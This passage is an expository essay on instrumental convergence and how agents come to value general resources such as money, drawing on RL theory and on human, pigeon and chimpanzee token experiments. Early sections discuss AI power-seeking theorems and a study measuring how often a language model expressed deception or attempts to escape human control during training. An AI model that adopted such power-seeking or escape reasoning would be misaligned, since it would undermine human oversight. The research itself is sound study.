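An agent that is happy with anything except medicine should take the first voucher, which always satisfies it, while the second does so only 5/6 of the time. An agent that wants only medicine should take the second, which provides medicine half the time, compared with a third for the first. Tarsney uses a general version of this example to prove that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict the choices of random agents, since some mainly need to avoid the worst outcome and others mainly need to secure the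 best one.

He concludes that the theory predicts most about agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, because being able to bring about almost any outcome is better than almost any alternative. It predicts much less about agents with many competitors, because seeking power is then risky and means giving up other things, such as a quiet private life. Similarly, someone who wants the friend's company would have to miss the park to earn a coin.

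### Useful does not mean pursued

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates two claims that are easy to confuse. Goal realization is the claim that certain things, such as money, would help with a wide range of goals. Goal pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents would pursue those things. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

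In the coin world, suppose the only coin belongs to someone else and the learner receives a penalty of 5 for taking it. If the goal is a coat, M is still worth 1 to a learner that is already there. But stealing the coin to get there is worth 0.9 − 5 = −4.1, so the learner leaves it alone. Averaging the value of M over goals leaves out the penalty for reaching M.

Tarsney considers a similar possibility, that an agent might dislike seeking power. He accepts that because of this possibility, we could never be nearly certain that an agent would seek power. But he suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, it is as likely to like seeking power as to dislike it, so it might still be more likely than not to choose power.

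Thorstad doubts that we should reason as if we knew nothing. He gives helping an old lady across the street a value of 1 and robbing her a value of −100. We can describe a person with those values swapped, but that doesn't mean Thorstad could easily have become that person. Likewise, most rearrangements of an agent's values favour power, but that is little evidence of what a trained agent will value. He expects broadly trained models to avoid the mistake of simple agents that collected keys and ignored the chests. Turner and colleagues agree that designers try to choose good rewards, but warn that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

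This objection is strong because the original theorems don't model training. They show that an agent with arbitrarily assigned goals would often find a coin useful. Predicting whether a particular learner will pursue coins requires knowing what its training rewarded and how it generalizes.

Thorstad also shows that the results depend on how one divides the world into states. He imagines replacing an agent's shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there.

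The same problem arises in the park if we count sitting with the friend on each of a hundred benches as a separate ending with its own random reward. The park's POWER then rises from 0.5 to 0.99, above M's 0.8, although the friend's company is no different. One could reply that a sensible agent would value all the benches about equally. Thorstad is sympathetic to this kind of reply, but notes that making it means giving up the counting argument. With successor features, the benches could all share one feature for the friend's company, so they would get the same reward and the park's POWER would return to 0.5. The ranking would then depend on the choice of features instead of the number of states.

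### Evidence from a language model

In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning makes a language model more likely to express the kinds of reasoning the theory leads people to expect. They gave the same 76 tasks to 16 versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, saved at different stages of the training that followed its initial training on text prediction. In the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the model's answers to problems such as mathematics and coding. Another AI model judged whether each response to the 76 tasks showed the expected kinds of reasoning.

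Preference training raised the share of responses that did so from 25.0 to 38.2 percent. The share peaked at 46.1 percent early in the reinforcement learning that followed, then fell to 11.8 percent in the final version. More reinforcement learning therefore didn't steadily increase the behaviour. The exact rates are uncertain because the set of tasks was small and a second AI judge agreed with the first on only 69 percent of responses on average.

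The benchmark's six groups of tasks concern deception and attempts to escape human control. None tests whether a model acquires resources, so the results are only indirect evidence about money. Alparslan and colleagues also caution that what the model wrote in response to a scenario does not establish that it has a corresponding goal.

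## Choosing cities for their gems: experiments on how people transfer resource knowledge

Experiments can show how people generalize from familiar goals to new ones. Participants first learn where to find several resources while prices vary, then face prices that never came up in training. Those who go to the same place regardless of price are relying on values that ignore the goal. Those who choose the best place at the new prices, even if it was never the best in training, are planning. Those who consider only the places that were best in training, and pick whichever is worth most at the new prices, are reusing old solutions, as a learner with successor features and generalized policy improvement (GPI) would.

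Tomov, Schulz and Gershman (2021), in *Multi-task reinforcement learning in humans*, ran three exploratory experiments and a large preregistered one. Participants made two successive decisions to reach outcomes with several features, and the reward for each feature changed from task to task. The researchers compared people's choices with four kinds of algorithm: a planner, a model-free learner, one that reuses policies, and one that estimates values across tasks, as a goal-conditioned value function does. They concluded that participants who could learn the task reused earlier policies. In a 2019 preprint, Tomov and colleagues had called the evidence strong and had not restricted the claim to people who learned the task. The restriction makes sense, because someone who never found a good policy in training has none to reuse.

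### The gem game

In *Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks*, Hall-McMaster, Tomov and colleagues (2025) turned the idea into a game that 38 people played in a brain scanner. In the game, a criminal mastermind has hidden gems of three shapes in Sydney, Tokyo, New York and London. On each trial, participants saw the selling price of each shape, which ranged from -$2 to $2. After a short delay, the four cities appeared, and participants had 1.5 seconds to pick one. Their profit was the number of gems of each shape in that city times the shape's price, summed over the three shapes.

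At the start of each block, participants didn't know what each city held. They learned this over 32 training trials, seeing the gems and the profit after each choice. They then completed 20 test trials with new prices and no feedback, mixed with 16 more training trials. Each person played six blocks, with the gems moved to different cities each time, and earned a bonus that depended on total profit.

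The table gives the profit for every combination of prices and city. "City 1" means whichever city held the first collection of gems in that block.

| | City 1 | City 2 | City 3 | City 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of each gem | 120, 50, 110 | 90, 80, 190 | 140, 150, 40 | 60, 200, 20 |
| Training prices 1, −1, 0 | 70 | 10 | −10 | −140 |
| Training prices −1, 1, 0 | −70 | −10 | 10 | 140 |
| Training prices 1, −2, 0 | 20 | −70 | −160 | −340 |
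| Training prices −2, 1, 0 | −190 | −100 | −130 | 80 |
| Test prices 2, −1, −1 | 80 | −90 | 90 | −100 |
| Test prices −1, 1, 1 | 40 | 180 | 50 | 160 |
| Test prices 1, −1, 1 | 180 | 200 | 30 | −120 |
| Test prices 1, 1, −1 | 60 | −20 | 250 | 240 |

The best choice is always city 1 or city 4 in training, but always city 2 or city 3 at the test prices.

When the test prices are 1, −1 and 1, city 1 earns 120 − 50 + 110 = 180, city 2 earns 90 − 80 + 190 = 200, city 3 earns 30, and city 4 loses 120. A planner that knows all four cities picks city 2. A learner that has kept two policies from training, "go to city 1" and "go to city 4", compares 180 with −120 and picks city 1.

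That second prediction depends on what the learner has kept from training. Standard GPI scores every available action, and in a one-step game a city's successor features are its gems, so a learner that remembered the gems in city 2 would also find the 200. Hall-McMaster and colleagues assume a learner that considers only the solutions that worked in training, so their experiment mainly tests whether people narrow their options in this way.

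### What people chose

Participants learned the training tasks well, choosing the best city on 82.9 percent of training trials (chance was 25 percent). They chose city 1 or city 4 on 68.8 percent of test trials (chance was 50 percent), though neither was ever the best choice. They chose the better of those two cities on 63.7 percent of all test trials (chance was 25 percent).

Participants didn't lose much by doing this. They earned an average of 147 per test trial, compared with about 77 for random choices. Based on the table, a perfect planner would earn 180 and a perfect reuser 165. The best city was never more than 20 points ahead of the better training city. Hall-McMaster and colleagues consider this a main limitation, since people might have considered all four cities if the neglected ones had offered more.

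About half the participants showed the full pattern that reuse predicts, and the other half showed only part of it. After the scan, participants estimated how many gems each city had held in the last block. Those with less accurate estimates for cities 2 and 3, which had been poor choices in training, also reused old solutions more (a correlation of 0.49). Some of them may have been planning with an incomplete memory of these cities. Hall-McMaster and colleagues acknowledge that their design can rule out planning with complete knowledge but not planning with partial knowledge.

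### What would a goal-blind cache choose?

The paper reports that simply repeating earlier choices can't explain how people behaved at the new prices. Its gem counts and prices also make it possible to test the goal-blind cache described earlier. (The calculation that follows is plain arithmetic on those numbers and does not appear in the paper.)

Suppose a learner uses the prices to choose well in training but caches only the average profit from each city. If it visits each city only when that city is best, it earns 70 and 20 from city 1, an average of 45, and 140 and 80 from city 4, an average of 110. If it relied on these averages at test, it would pick city 4 every time and earn an average of 45 per trial, less than it would by choosing at random.

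People did the reverse, choosing city 1 on 42.5 percent of test trials and city 4 on 26.3 percent. But this comparison with people's overall preference is weaker evidence than it looks, because the cache's preference for city 4 comes from the selection effect that made the field look as good as the coin. If the learner had visited every city equally often at every training price, cities 1 and 2 would tie for first with an average of −42.5, followed by city 4 at −65 and city 3 at −72.5.

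A better test is how often people pick the better of the two training cities, because the result expected from cached values doesn't depend on how often the learner visited each city. Cached values are the same at all prices. City 1 is better at half the test prices and city 4 at the other half, and each set of test prices came up equally often, so a learner choosing between these cities without regard to price would pick the better one half the time. When people chose one of these two cities, they picked the better one 92.9 percent of the time.

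Cached values could still have helped people shortlist cities. Hall-McMaster and colleagues mention hybrid models in which cached values pick out a few promising options and planning decides among them. In the gem game, cities 1 and 4 would be shortlisted for their high cached values, and a quick calculation at the current prices would decide between them. People would then make the same choices as if they had reused policies. In everyday life, a person might think of money first because it has so often been useful, then check whether it would help this time.

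### Could a goal-conditioned value function do the same?

At three of the four sets of test prices, people most often made the choice that reuse predicts. At the prices 1, 1, −1, they split evenly between the reuser's choice, city 4, and the planner's choice, city 3. Hall-McMaster and colleagues point out that this is the only set in which the first two prices are both positive. In every training task and the other three test tasks, those two prices had opposite signs.

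A goal-conditioned value function offers an explanation. Suppose a learner estimates a city's profit as

V(city, prices) = a × price 1 + b × price 2 + d × price 3

with separate weights a, b and d for each city, all starting at zero. The third gem's price was 0 throughout training, so d never changes. With enough practice at each city, a and b settle at the true numbers of the first two gems. The learner then handles new prices as if the third gem didn't exist:

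| Test prices | City 1 | City 2 | City 3 | City 4 | This learner's choice | Reuser's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, −1, −1 | 190 | 100 | 130 | −80 | City 1 | City 1 |
| −1, 1, 1 | −70 | −10 | 10 | 140 | City 4 | City 4 |
| 1, −1, 1 | 70 | 10 | −10 | −140 | City 1 | City 1 |
| 1, 1, −1 | 170 | 170 | 290 | 260 | City 3 | City 4 |

Its choices match the reuser's in three cases. In the fourth, it values city 3 slightly above city 4, so a learner with slightly noisy choices would split them between the two, much as people did. This version is deliberately simple and assumes exact values for cities that people seldom visited in training. But after seeing the results, Hall-McMaster and colleagues also worked out predictions for a goal-conditioned function. They found that these predictions resembled people's choices and concluded that the function could be an alternative explanation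 for the behaviour.

A learner that uses successor features would treat the third gem differently. Feedback showed how many of each gem a city held even when a gem was worthless, so this learner could store the numbers and use them when the price changed. The goal-conditioned learner above stores only what affects profit, so it has no stored information about a worthless gem when that gem becomes valuable. Test prices would be informative if the two learners responded differently to the third gem, but they respond the same way at three of the four sets of prices in this experiment.

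### Evidence from the brain scans

For further evidence, Hall-McMaster and colleagues trained a statistical classifier to recognize which city a person had chosen, using brain activity recorded during feedback on training trials. They then applied it to test trials to see which cities the brain activity resembled while people faced new prices. With four cities, chance is 25 percent.

In occipitotemporal cortex, a region toward the back of the brain involved in vision, the classifier gave the better training city an average probability of 28.1 percent. In dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which some researchers think encodes policies, the figure was 25.9 percent. Both were reliably above chance, but by a few points at most. Both regions also showed a stronger signal for the better training city than for the city that was actually best.

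This could simply reflect the city that participants were about to choose. When the researchers left out trials on which people chose that city, the signal remained in the visual region but not in the prefrontal one. The signal in the visual region was also present as soon as the four cities appeared on screen. Blood flow lags behind brain activity by several seconds, so people had probably begun to recall the city before they saw it. Participants with a stronger signal in this region reused the better training city more often (a correlation of 0.45).

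The results are hard to explain with a simple goal-conditioned function, which would have to evaluate all the cities before comparing them. At the prices 1, 1, −1, it should activate cities 3 and 4 about equally, since their estimated values are similar and people chose them equally often. Instead, the signal was stronger for city 4 and at chance for city 3.

The scans also didn't support a central part of the successor-feature account, that people value a city by predicting its gems. If they do, the gem numbers should be detectable too. The researchers trained a second classifier to recognize the twelve numbers used in the game, but it detected none of them reliably above chance on test trials in any of the four regions examined. One possible reason is that they trained this classifier on a separate memory task, in which the brain may represent numbers differently. Participants also saw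 each set of test prices five times per block, so they might have calculated a profit once and then remembered their choice. Or they might never have used the gem numbers, and chosen by how much the new prices resembled old ones.

### What a coin would be worth in the gem game

The gem game lacks the feature that makes money puzzling, which is that money has no use until it is exchanged. Gems turn into profit at once, at prices shown on the screen. Participants also never had to discover what a gem was good for, because before the scan they had learned how to calculate profit and had to work through three examples correctly. The experiment therefore tests how people apply knowledge of resources to new prices, but not how a general medium such as money acquires value.

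Such a test could use the same numbers. Suppose people had to choose a city before learning which of the four test prices applied. City 3 would be the best choice, with an average profit of 105. Now suppose they could instead take a voucher that, like the coin, let them wait and pick any city after the prices appeared. The voucher would be worth 180 to a perfect planner.

If neither learner had used this voucher before, a goal-blind cache would start its value at zero and raise it only after profitable trips. A reuser that had learned that the voucher led to a choice among cities could value it at 165 straight away, using only its two old policies. Whether people would do the same is unknown, because in the actual game the prices always came first.

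### When an old goal won't switch off

People adjusted well to the prices in the gem game, but they do worse when their previous goal was to avoid a loss. In *Humans perseverate on punishment avoidance goals in multigoal reinforcement learning* (Sharp, Russek and colleagues, 2022), 192 people chose repeatedly between two actions. Each action could produce a gold circle, a black circle, both or neither, with probabilities that drifted over time. When the goal was to seek reward, a gold circle earned them a point and a black one had no effect. When the goal was to avoid punishment, a black circle lost them a point and a gold one had no effect. The screen showed what each circle was currently worth while people decided.

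Sharp and colleagues looked for three strategies. A model-based learner tracks how likely each action is to produce each circle, and considers only the circle that matters for the current goal. A model-free learner repeats actions that won points and avoids actions that lost them, whatever the current goal. In the third strategy, which they call goal perseveration, the learner tracks the same probabilities as a model-based learner but always seeks gold and avoids black at the same time.

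The strategies come apart when the goal changes. Suppose the last action produced a black circle:

| Goal on the last trial | Goal now | Model-based | Model-free | Goal perseveration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid punishment | Seek reward | Ignores the black circle | Avoids the action | Avoids the action |
| Seek reward | Avoid punishment | Avoids the action | Ignores the black circle | Avoids the action |

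In terms of successor features, a perseverating learner correctly predicts what each action will produce but fails to update the reward weights. For example, suppose one action produces gold 80 percent of the time and black 60 percent, while the other produces gold 50 percent of the time and black 10 percent. When the goal is to seek reward, the first action is better because it is worth 0.8 and the second is worth 0.5. A perseverating learner still subtracts the probability of black, so it values the first action at 0.2 and the second at 0.4, and wrongly picks the second.

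People used a mixture of strategies. The model-based strategy clearly influenced their choices, more when they were seeking reward than when they were avoiding punishment. They also showed evidence of model-free learning under both goals. They perseverated mainly by continuing to avoid black circles when these were harmless, and there was only weak evidence that they kept chasing gold when it was worthless. People avoided punishment at least as much when that goal was rare, but they planned more for reward when reward goals were common.

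Goals changed on about 42 percent of trials, so ignoring them reduced earnings. In simulations, the model-based learner earned around 40 percent more than the perseverating one. But a learner that perseverated only when avoiding black circles, and planned when seeking reward, avoided punishment just as well as a full planner, though it earned somewhat less reward. That may partly explain why the habit is hard to drop, and the researchers also suggest an evolutionary reason.

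A goal-blind cache explained very little in the gem game, but in Sharp and colleagues' task people showed some goal-blind learning alongside planning. Some kept acting as if an outcome mattered when the screen showed it was worth zero. The task gives only weak evidence that people keep pursuing a reward after it has lost its worth, as Mill's lover of money does, but clear evidence that they keep avoiding a harmless outcome. By analogy, the fear of being without money might outlast its usefulness more easily than the pleasure of having it, though the experiment used points and circles and didn't test this.

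### Fruit for new animals

Experience with several goals can also help people learn where resources are. In *Multi-task Learning in the Human Brain* (Ludwig, Siegel and Schulz, 2025), 42 people collected fruit from a market to feed to animals with different tastes. They had learned the animals' tastes beforehand but had to discover where the fruits were. They made two left-or-right choices that took them past two fruits, and the layout stayed the same for nine trials. The first six trials involved one, two or three different animals, and the last three each involved a new one.

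Ludwig and colleagues compared people with a planner that remembers where the fruits are, a model-free learner that stores separate values for each animal, and an equal mixture of the two. In the first six trials, the mixture fitted 26 participants best. With new animals, the planner fitted 24 best. Nobody behaved like the pure model-free learner in either part. This shift would be expected if people use both kinds of knowledge, because values stored for a rabbit don't help them choose for a horse, so they would have to rely on remembering where the fruits are.

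Switching between animals made people slightly worse in the first six trials, but those who had fed more animals did better with the new ones. As with the swim in the river, experience with a wider range of goals helped people with a new one. Here, though, the benefit probably came from knowing more of the market, since those who had fed more animals had also explored more of it.

Planning fits better here than in the gem game, but the two studies don't directly contradict each other. Ludwig and colleagues didn't model a learner that reuses policies. Their participants also had only a few trials with each layout, so they had little time to settle on favourite routes.

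### Solving tomorrow's problem today

Reusing old policies works only if one of them is good enough for the new goal. That is why successor features gave the coin a value of 0 when the goal was a lamp. In *Preemptive Solving of Future Problems*, Carvalho, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2025) propose that people get around this limit by practising other goals in their imagination. For example, someone looking for a coffee shop might pass a grocery store, imagine how to get there, and remember the route for later.

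In multitask preplay, the agent replays a stretch of experience from one task and picks another goal that was within reach at the time. It uses a model of the world to simulate pursuing that goal from there. It then applies the TD rule to both the real and the simulated steps, and stores the results in a goal-conditioned value function. Preplay can therefore teach the agent about goals it passed by without reaching, whereas hindsight relabelling covers only goals it reached.

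Suppose lamps had always been on the shelf in the coin world. A learner buying a coat could simulate buying a lamp instead, which would raise V(M, lamp) toward 1. Repeated updates would then give earning the coin a value of 0.9 when the goal is a lamp. When the goal later became a lamp, the learner would immediately get a coin, without planning or ever having bought a lamp.

Carvalho and colleagues tested whether people do this in mazes, with 100 participants in each experiment. Participants practised fetching some objects, then had to fetch another that had been near one of them, which meant leaving the paths they had walked in training. People consistently succeeded, while goal-conditioned value functions and a version of successor features almost never did, because they had no experience of those parts of the maze. People also followed part of a practised path 62 percent of the time, and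 made their first move faster when they did, even though the path was longer. A planner working out the whole route afresh should take more time to plan a longer path.

In another experiment, a shortcut opened after training. The new route took 55 steps and the old one 61, yet people reused part of an old path on 63 percent of trials. This resembles the coat test, though here the old route still works and is only six steps longer. Participants who didn't notice the opening, or didn't trust an unfamiliar path, would also have behaved this way.

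People also match the algorithm less closely than the success rates suggest. In the shortcut experiment, preplay reused old paths 99.5 percent of the time, while depth-first search, one of the planning algorithms, reused them 39 percent of the time. On this measure alone, people were somewhat closer to depth-first search. The stronger evidence for preplay is how quickly people responded.

In one comparison, participants started either partway along a practised path, 56 steps from the new object, or in an unfamiliar place 44 steps away. They made their first move slightly faster from the familiar place, despite the longer journey. In further experiments, both starting points were the same distance from the object, but one was the spot where a practised path came closest to it. People were again faster there, although the route ahead didn't overlap with any practised path. This held even when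 they hadn't known during training which object they would later need, so they seem to have prepared for goals that nobody had yet given them.

Carvalho and colleagues call all this evidence indirect because a fast response could have other causes. They found similar reuse in a larger world based on the game Minecraft, where participants could see only their immediate surroundings during the test. People reused practised paths about 67 percent of the time, whether or not they had known in advance which stone to find.

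The researchers also gave artificial agents a version of this game with many interdependent subtasks, then tested them on 10,000 new maps. With enough variety in the training maps, agents that used preplay did better than agents that used the same kind of simulation only for the main task. The same subtasks tended to occur together on different maps, and the advantage depended partly on this regularity. Performance dropped when the researchers removed it.

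Preplay lets the agent plan when it is less busy, but the agent still needs a model of the world, as a planner does, and the simulations assumed it already had a perfect one. The agent must also decide which goals are worth simulating, and Carvalho and colleagues studied only the simplest way of choosing them. Someone with a coin in a well-stocked shop would have time to imagine only a small fraction of the possible purchases.

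## Tokens and money: evidence from animals and people

The gem game left out exchange, which psychologists have studied in animals since the 1930s using tokens. Tokens are objects or lights that an animal can trade for food or water but that are otherwise useless to it.

In these experiments, a reinforcer is anything that makes an animal more likely to repeat the behaviour that produced it. Food does this without any training, but a token does it only after the animal has learned to associate it with something like food, so the token is called a conditioned reinforcer. A token associated with two or more such things is a generalized conditioned reinforcer. B. F. Skinner, the psychologist who defined that term in 1953, used it to explain why money motivates people. He argued that generalized reinforcers should be stronger and more durable than specific ones, because an animal is more likely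 to want at least one of several things than to want a particular one. *Generalized Conditioned Reinforcement with Pigeons in a Token Economy* (DeFulio, Yankelevitz and colleagues, 2014) described the idea as plausible but hardly tested, since nearly all the animal research had used signals tied to a single reward.

"Reinforcer" is a looser word than "value" or "reward". A pigeon that pecks for a token may have learned that food tends to follow, or the token itself may have become rewarding. Some researchers think such stimuli mainly show an animal where it is on the way to food. In one of DeFulio and colleagues' control conditions, the token lights stayed off but the pigeons could still earn and exchange tokens. The birds saved far fewer tokens before exchanging them. That could be because the lights were rewarding or because the birds had lost track of how many tokens they had.

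### What should a thirsty pigeon pay for a food token?

Suppose a pigeon is hungry on half of its training days and thirsty on the other half. A green token buys food, a red one buys water and a white one buys either. The pigeon gets a reward of 1 for obtaining what it needs, and it always spends white tokens on that. The experimenter hands out all three colours equally often on both kinds of day. After training, they test the pigeon on a hungry day, a thirsty day and a day when it has already had all the food and water it wants.

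| Values of green, red and white tokens | Goal-blind cache | Goal-conditioned function | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| Thirsty | 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| Neither (new) | 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.67 | 0, 0, 0 |

The goal-conditioned function here has the same simple form as in the lamp and friend examples, with one weight for hunger and another for thirst. As before, part of the value goes into the constant term, so the tokens seem worth something even to a pigeon that is neither hungry nor thirsty. The exact numbers depend on how hunger and thirst are coded.

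All three learners still value a general token when one need is met, since the white token is worth 1 on both hungry and thirsty days. Testing an animal for this therefore doesn't show which learner it resembles. But if the animal stops wanting green tokens when it is thirsty, its values depend on its needs. If it stops wanting white tokens the first time it needs nothing, it has probably worked out the consequences.

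### Chimpanzees with poker chips

Natural History's *Pick from the Past* recounts how John Wolfe trained six young chimpanzees to use a slot machine. His experiments, published in 1936, and those of Cowles a year later also compared tokens that could buy something with worthless ones, and compared tokens with food as rewards for learning.

One of Wolfe's experiments, described by DeFulio and colleagues, comes close to the first of the two informative tests. Three chimpanzees chose repeatedly between yellow chips, which bought water, and black chips, which bought peanuts. They had gone 16 hours without food or 16 hours without water, and the experimenter switched between the two every two days. All three generally preferred the chips that matched their current need. The preference was even stronger in other chimpanzees that had gone 24 hours without food or water and had a chance to fill up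 on the other before choosing.

Cached values that ignore the animal's current goal couldn't produce this result if they were fixed, but they might if they changed quickly with experience. If a thirsty chimpanzee traded a few black chips for peanuts it didn't much want, the cached value of black chips would fall, and the chimpanzee would have two days to benefit before the next switch. Its first choices after each switch would show whether it needed to relearn the chips' values, because those choices come before any relearning.

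### Pigeons that could buy food, water or either

Wolfe had no chip that bought both food and water. DeFulio and colleagues added such a token in an experiment with six pigeons. The birds worked in a chamber with a food panel at one end and a water panel 50 centimetres away at the other. Their tokens were green, red and white lights, with the same uses as in the table. The two panels alternated, so a pigeon could choose between green and white tokens at some times and between red and white at others. It could spend a white token at either panel.

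In the first comparison, the birds had free food at home but had to earn their water. At the food panel they earned about twice as many white tokens as green ones, then usually walked across the chamber to buy water. Of all the white tokens they earned at either panel, they spent 92 percent on water. White tokens still motivated the birds even though one of the needs the tokens served was already met, as all three accounts predict.

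The choice at the water panel is a better test of Skinner's claim, because red and white tokens took the same number of pecks to earn and both could be exchanged for water. The pigeons earned an average of 3.65 white tokens for every red one, but the ratio ranged from 0.35 to 10.04 across birds, and only four of the six tended to prefer white. A planner with water as its only goal would have no preference. The cache in the table would favor white, but its training included red tokens received on hungry days too. These pigeons had earned red tokens only when water was scarce, so a cache trained on their experience should also have assigned red a high value. DeFulio and colleagues advise caution because the results varied widely between birds. In their next experiment, the pigeons showed no consistent preference when every token took one peck to earn.

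That experiment also varied the birds' needs. When water was scarce, they earned many more red tokens than green and spent white tokens mainly on water. When food was scarce, they earned many more green tokens than red and spent white tokens almost entirely on food. The values of the specific tokens had evidently changed with the birds' needs. But the results come from the last nine sessions of each condition, and the birds could have relearned cached values by then.

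DeFulio and colleagues also raised the number of pecks needed to earn each type of token. Hungry pigeons stopped earning the specific red and green tokens when these required 25 pecks, but sometimes did not cut back as much on the general white tokens until these required 100. The experiment's design could explain this difference without any special attachment to general tokens. When specific tokens required many pecks, a bird at either panel could earn a white token with fewer pecks instead, but when white tokens required many, a hungry bird at the water panel had no easier way to earn a token it could exchange for food. A planner would therefore also peck more for white tokens than for specific ones.

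### Two needs at once

In these experiments only one commodity was scarce at a time, so DeFulio and colleagues thought their general tokens might be closer to specific ones. Tan and Hackenberg (2015), in *Pigeons’ Demand and Preference for Specific and Generalized Conditioned Reinforcers*, tested general tokens with six new pigeons that had to earn all their food and water during the sessions. They increased the work required to earn each token, both across sessions and within a session.

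| | Food tokens | General tokens | Water tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the pigeon had to earn | Food | Food and water | Water |
| Price beyond which demand fell steeply (standardized units) | 331 | 215 | 99 |
| Last price paid when it rose within a session (pecks) | 280 | 207 | 214 |

The differences in the middle row are statistically reliable, but those in the bottom row are not. Skinner's claim would suggest that the general token ranks highest, but it does not on either measure. Spending a general token took an extra peck, though Tan and Hackenberg think this mattered little at high prices. The general token's figures combine demand for food with demand for water, so it is not surprising that demand for it lasted longer than demand for water tokens but not as long as demand for food tokens.

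The pigeons then chose between pairs of tokens at equal prices, with both food and water scarce. They strongly preferred food tokens to general tokens, and general tokens to water tokens. A goal-blind learner could make all of these choices if it stored a high value for food tokens, a middling value for general tokens and a low value for water tokens.

The pigeons' purchases are harder to explain in this way. They spent most of their general tokens on water when the other option was a food token, and on food when it was a water token. A single fixed value for each purchase would favour the same purchase both times. The birds therefore took account of their needs when they spent a general token, like the shopper in the coin world who knows the day's goal. They could do this even if the value they put on earning the token was goal-blind.

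The pigeons also learned to use this token very quickly. Pecking a white token made a green and a red token appear, and the bird pecked one of them to get food or water. Because the birds already knew what green and red tokens did, Tan and Hackenberg didn't have to train them to work for white ones. Bootstrapping from the values of the green and red tokens would produce this quick learning, as would planning.

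### When nothing is missing

The last row of the table of predictions, in which the animal needs neither food nor water, is the most informative. Andrade and Hackenberg (2017) created this situation in *Substitution Effects in a Generalized Token Economy with Pigeons*, using four pigeons from the earlier research. At first the birds had to earn all their food and water in daily 90-minute sessions. When every token required five pecks, three birds earned mostly general tokens and the fourth earned mostly specific ones. When tokens at one panel required ten times as many pecks, three birds switched to general tokens from the other panel and exchanged them for whichever of food or water had become harder to earn. The fourth did so when the requirement had risen twentyfold.

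The researchers then made food and water freely available outside the sessions. The pigeons earned and exchanged far fewer tokens, but they didn't stop completely. The tokens may have become slightly rewarding in themselves, but that can't explain all of the remaining pecking, because some also continued in a condition in which the birds got no tokens but could still earn food and water. The pigeons might still have wanted an occasional snack, for example.

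The drop doesn't distinguish between the accounts either, because each condition lasted until the birds' choices among tokens were stable, which would have given even a goal-blind cache time to adjust. A better test would be the first few minutes of the first session with free food, before the pigeon had spent any tokens. A pigeon that plans would stop working for tokens at once, while one relying on a goal-blind cache would keep working. Andrade and Hackenberg cite a 1987 study that came closer to this test, in which a flashing light that had been paired with food and water kept animals performing a learned task when they were neither hungry nor thirsty. That test was very short, with only five trials per session.

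*Pick from the Past* describes a monkey named Trader who wouldn't eat bread but occasionally handed in the green chips that bought it. He also sometimes offered yellow chips, which bought nothing, usually just after a large helping of his favourite food. The article concludes that Trader liked making a deal for its own sake. If so, he found the exchange rewarding rather than the chips, since a monkey that loved chips would have kept them. One monkey's habits are weak evidence, but some research on people also suggests that trading is rewarding in itself.

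### Money as a tool and money as a drug

Lea and Webley think money exploits two instincts, trading and playing with objects. In their view, people evolved to enjoy trading because exchanging favours helped them survive, and money now triggers that enjoyment even when the exchange brings no benefit. In their Drug Theory, this enjoyment makes people want money in addition to its usefulness as a tool.

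They count Skinner's explanation as a drug theory, even though his tokens get their power from what they buy, because his animal doesn't need to understand what a token is for. It wants the token only because the token was paired with rewards in the past. A cognitive psychologist who thought the animal saw the token as a means to an end would have a tool theory. A cached value is between the two, since it requires no understanding, as in Skinner's account, but drops once tokens stop buying things, as a tool's value should.

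Lea and Webley base their case for the drug view partly on a 2004 brain-imaging experiment in which the prospect of immediate money activated brain areas associated with immediate reward. The "money" consisted of vouchers for an online bookshop, so participants could not get a book until days later. Lea and Webley argue that Tool Theory predicts the opposite result, because a tool should matter only for the rewards it brings later.

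This argument is weaker if the brain areas respond to changes in expected value. In TD learning, unexpected news of a reward produces a prediction error when the news arrives, which can be long before the reward does. Suppose someone hands the coin world's learner a coin when it expects nothing. M is worth 1, so the prediction error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, even though the coin gives no reward. We would therefore expect a learner that wants vouchers only to get books to respond to a voucher immediately.

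Lea and Webley also draw on older writers. The sociologist Georg Simmel described a miser whose life centres on money rather than on anything it could buy. Max Weber thought that early Protestants approved of working for money but not of spending it on pleasures, so they could only accumulate it. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued that a motive can become independent of the needs it began with and sustain itself. Like Mill's description, these have the weakness that they don't rule out hoarding money for security, status or influence, which Lea and Webley count as further uses of money as a tool. They accept that a sufficiently elaborate Tool Theory could almost certainly explain everything they attribute to money acting as a drug.

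Tool Theory also accounts well for a case that puzzles economists, in which prisoners of war used cigarettes as money and a cigarette generally traded for more than it was worth to smoke. A cigarette's value comes from its best available use, so if smoking it is worth 0.5 to a prisoner and the bread it buys is worth 1, the cigarette is worth 1. A non-smoker has just as good a reason to want it, because he can trade it for the same bread.

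Clear evidence for Drug Theory would be money that motivates people even when it serves no purpose. Lea and Webley say that if this never happened, their theory would collapse. In the coin world, such motivation would mean that the coin itself gives a reward of c. A decisive experiment would have to let people learn that a currency is worthless, remove any social benefit from holding it, and test whether they keep working for it after a cached value would have faded.

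### Wanting what other people want

People can also acquire such a reward without direct experience. Rigoli and Lennon (2025), in *Cultural Incentive Learning*, propose that culture changes which things people want for their own sake. They distinguish a person's model of what leads to what from the rewards that person attaches to outcomes, and propose two ways the rewards change. One is conditioned reinforcement, either from one's own experience or from watching someone else's. The other is imitation, in which people infer what others are pursuing and start to want it too.

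Rigoli and Lennon's evidence for conditioned reinforcement includes a rat experiment like the one Daw and colleagues cited. The experimenters showed rats a visual cue before giving them sugar water, then put them off the sugar by making them ill. The rats still pressed a lever to see the cue. Rigoli and Lennon conclude that the cue had become an end in itself, but a cached value that the illness never changed would explain the result equally well. To distinguish these explanations, the experimenters would have to keep showing the cue without sugar until a cached value had faded, then see whether the rats still pressed the lever.

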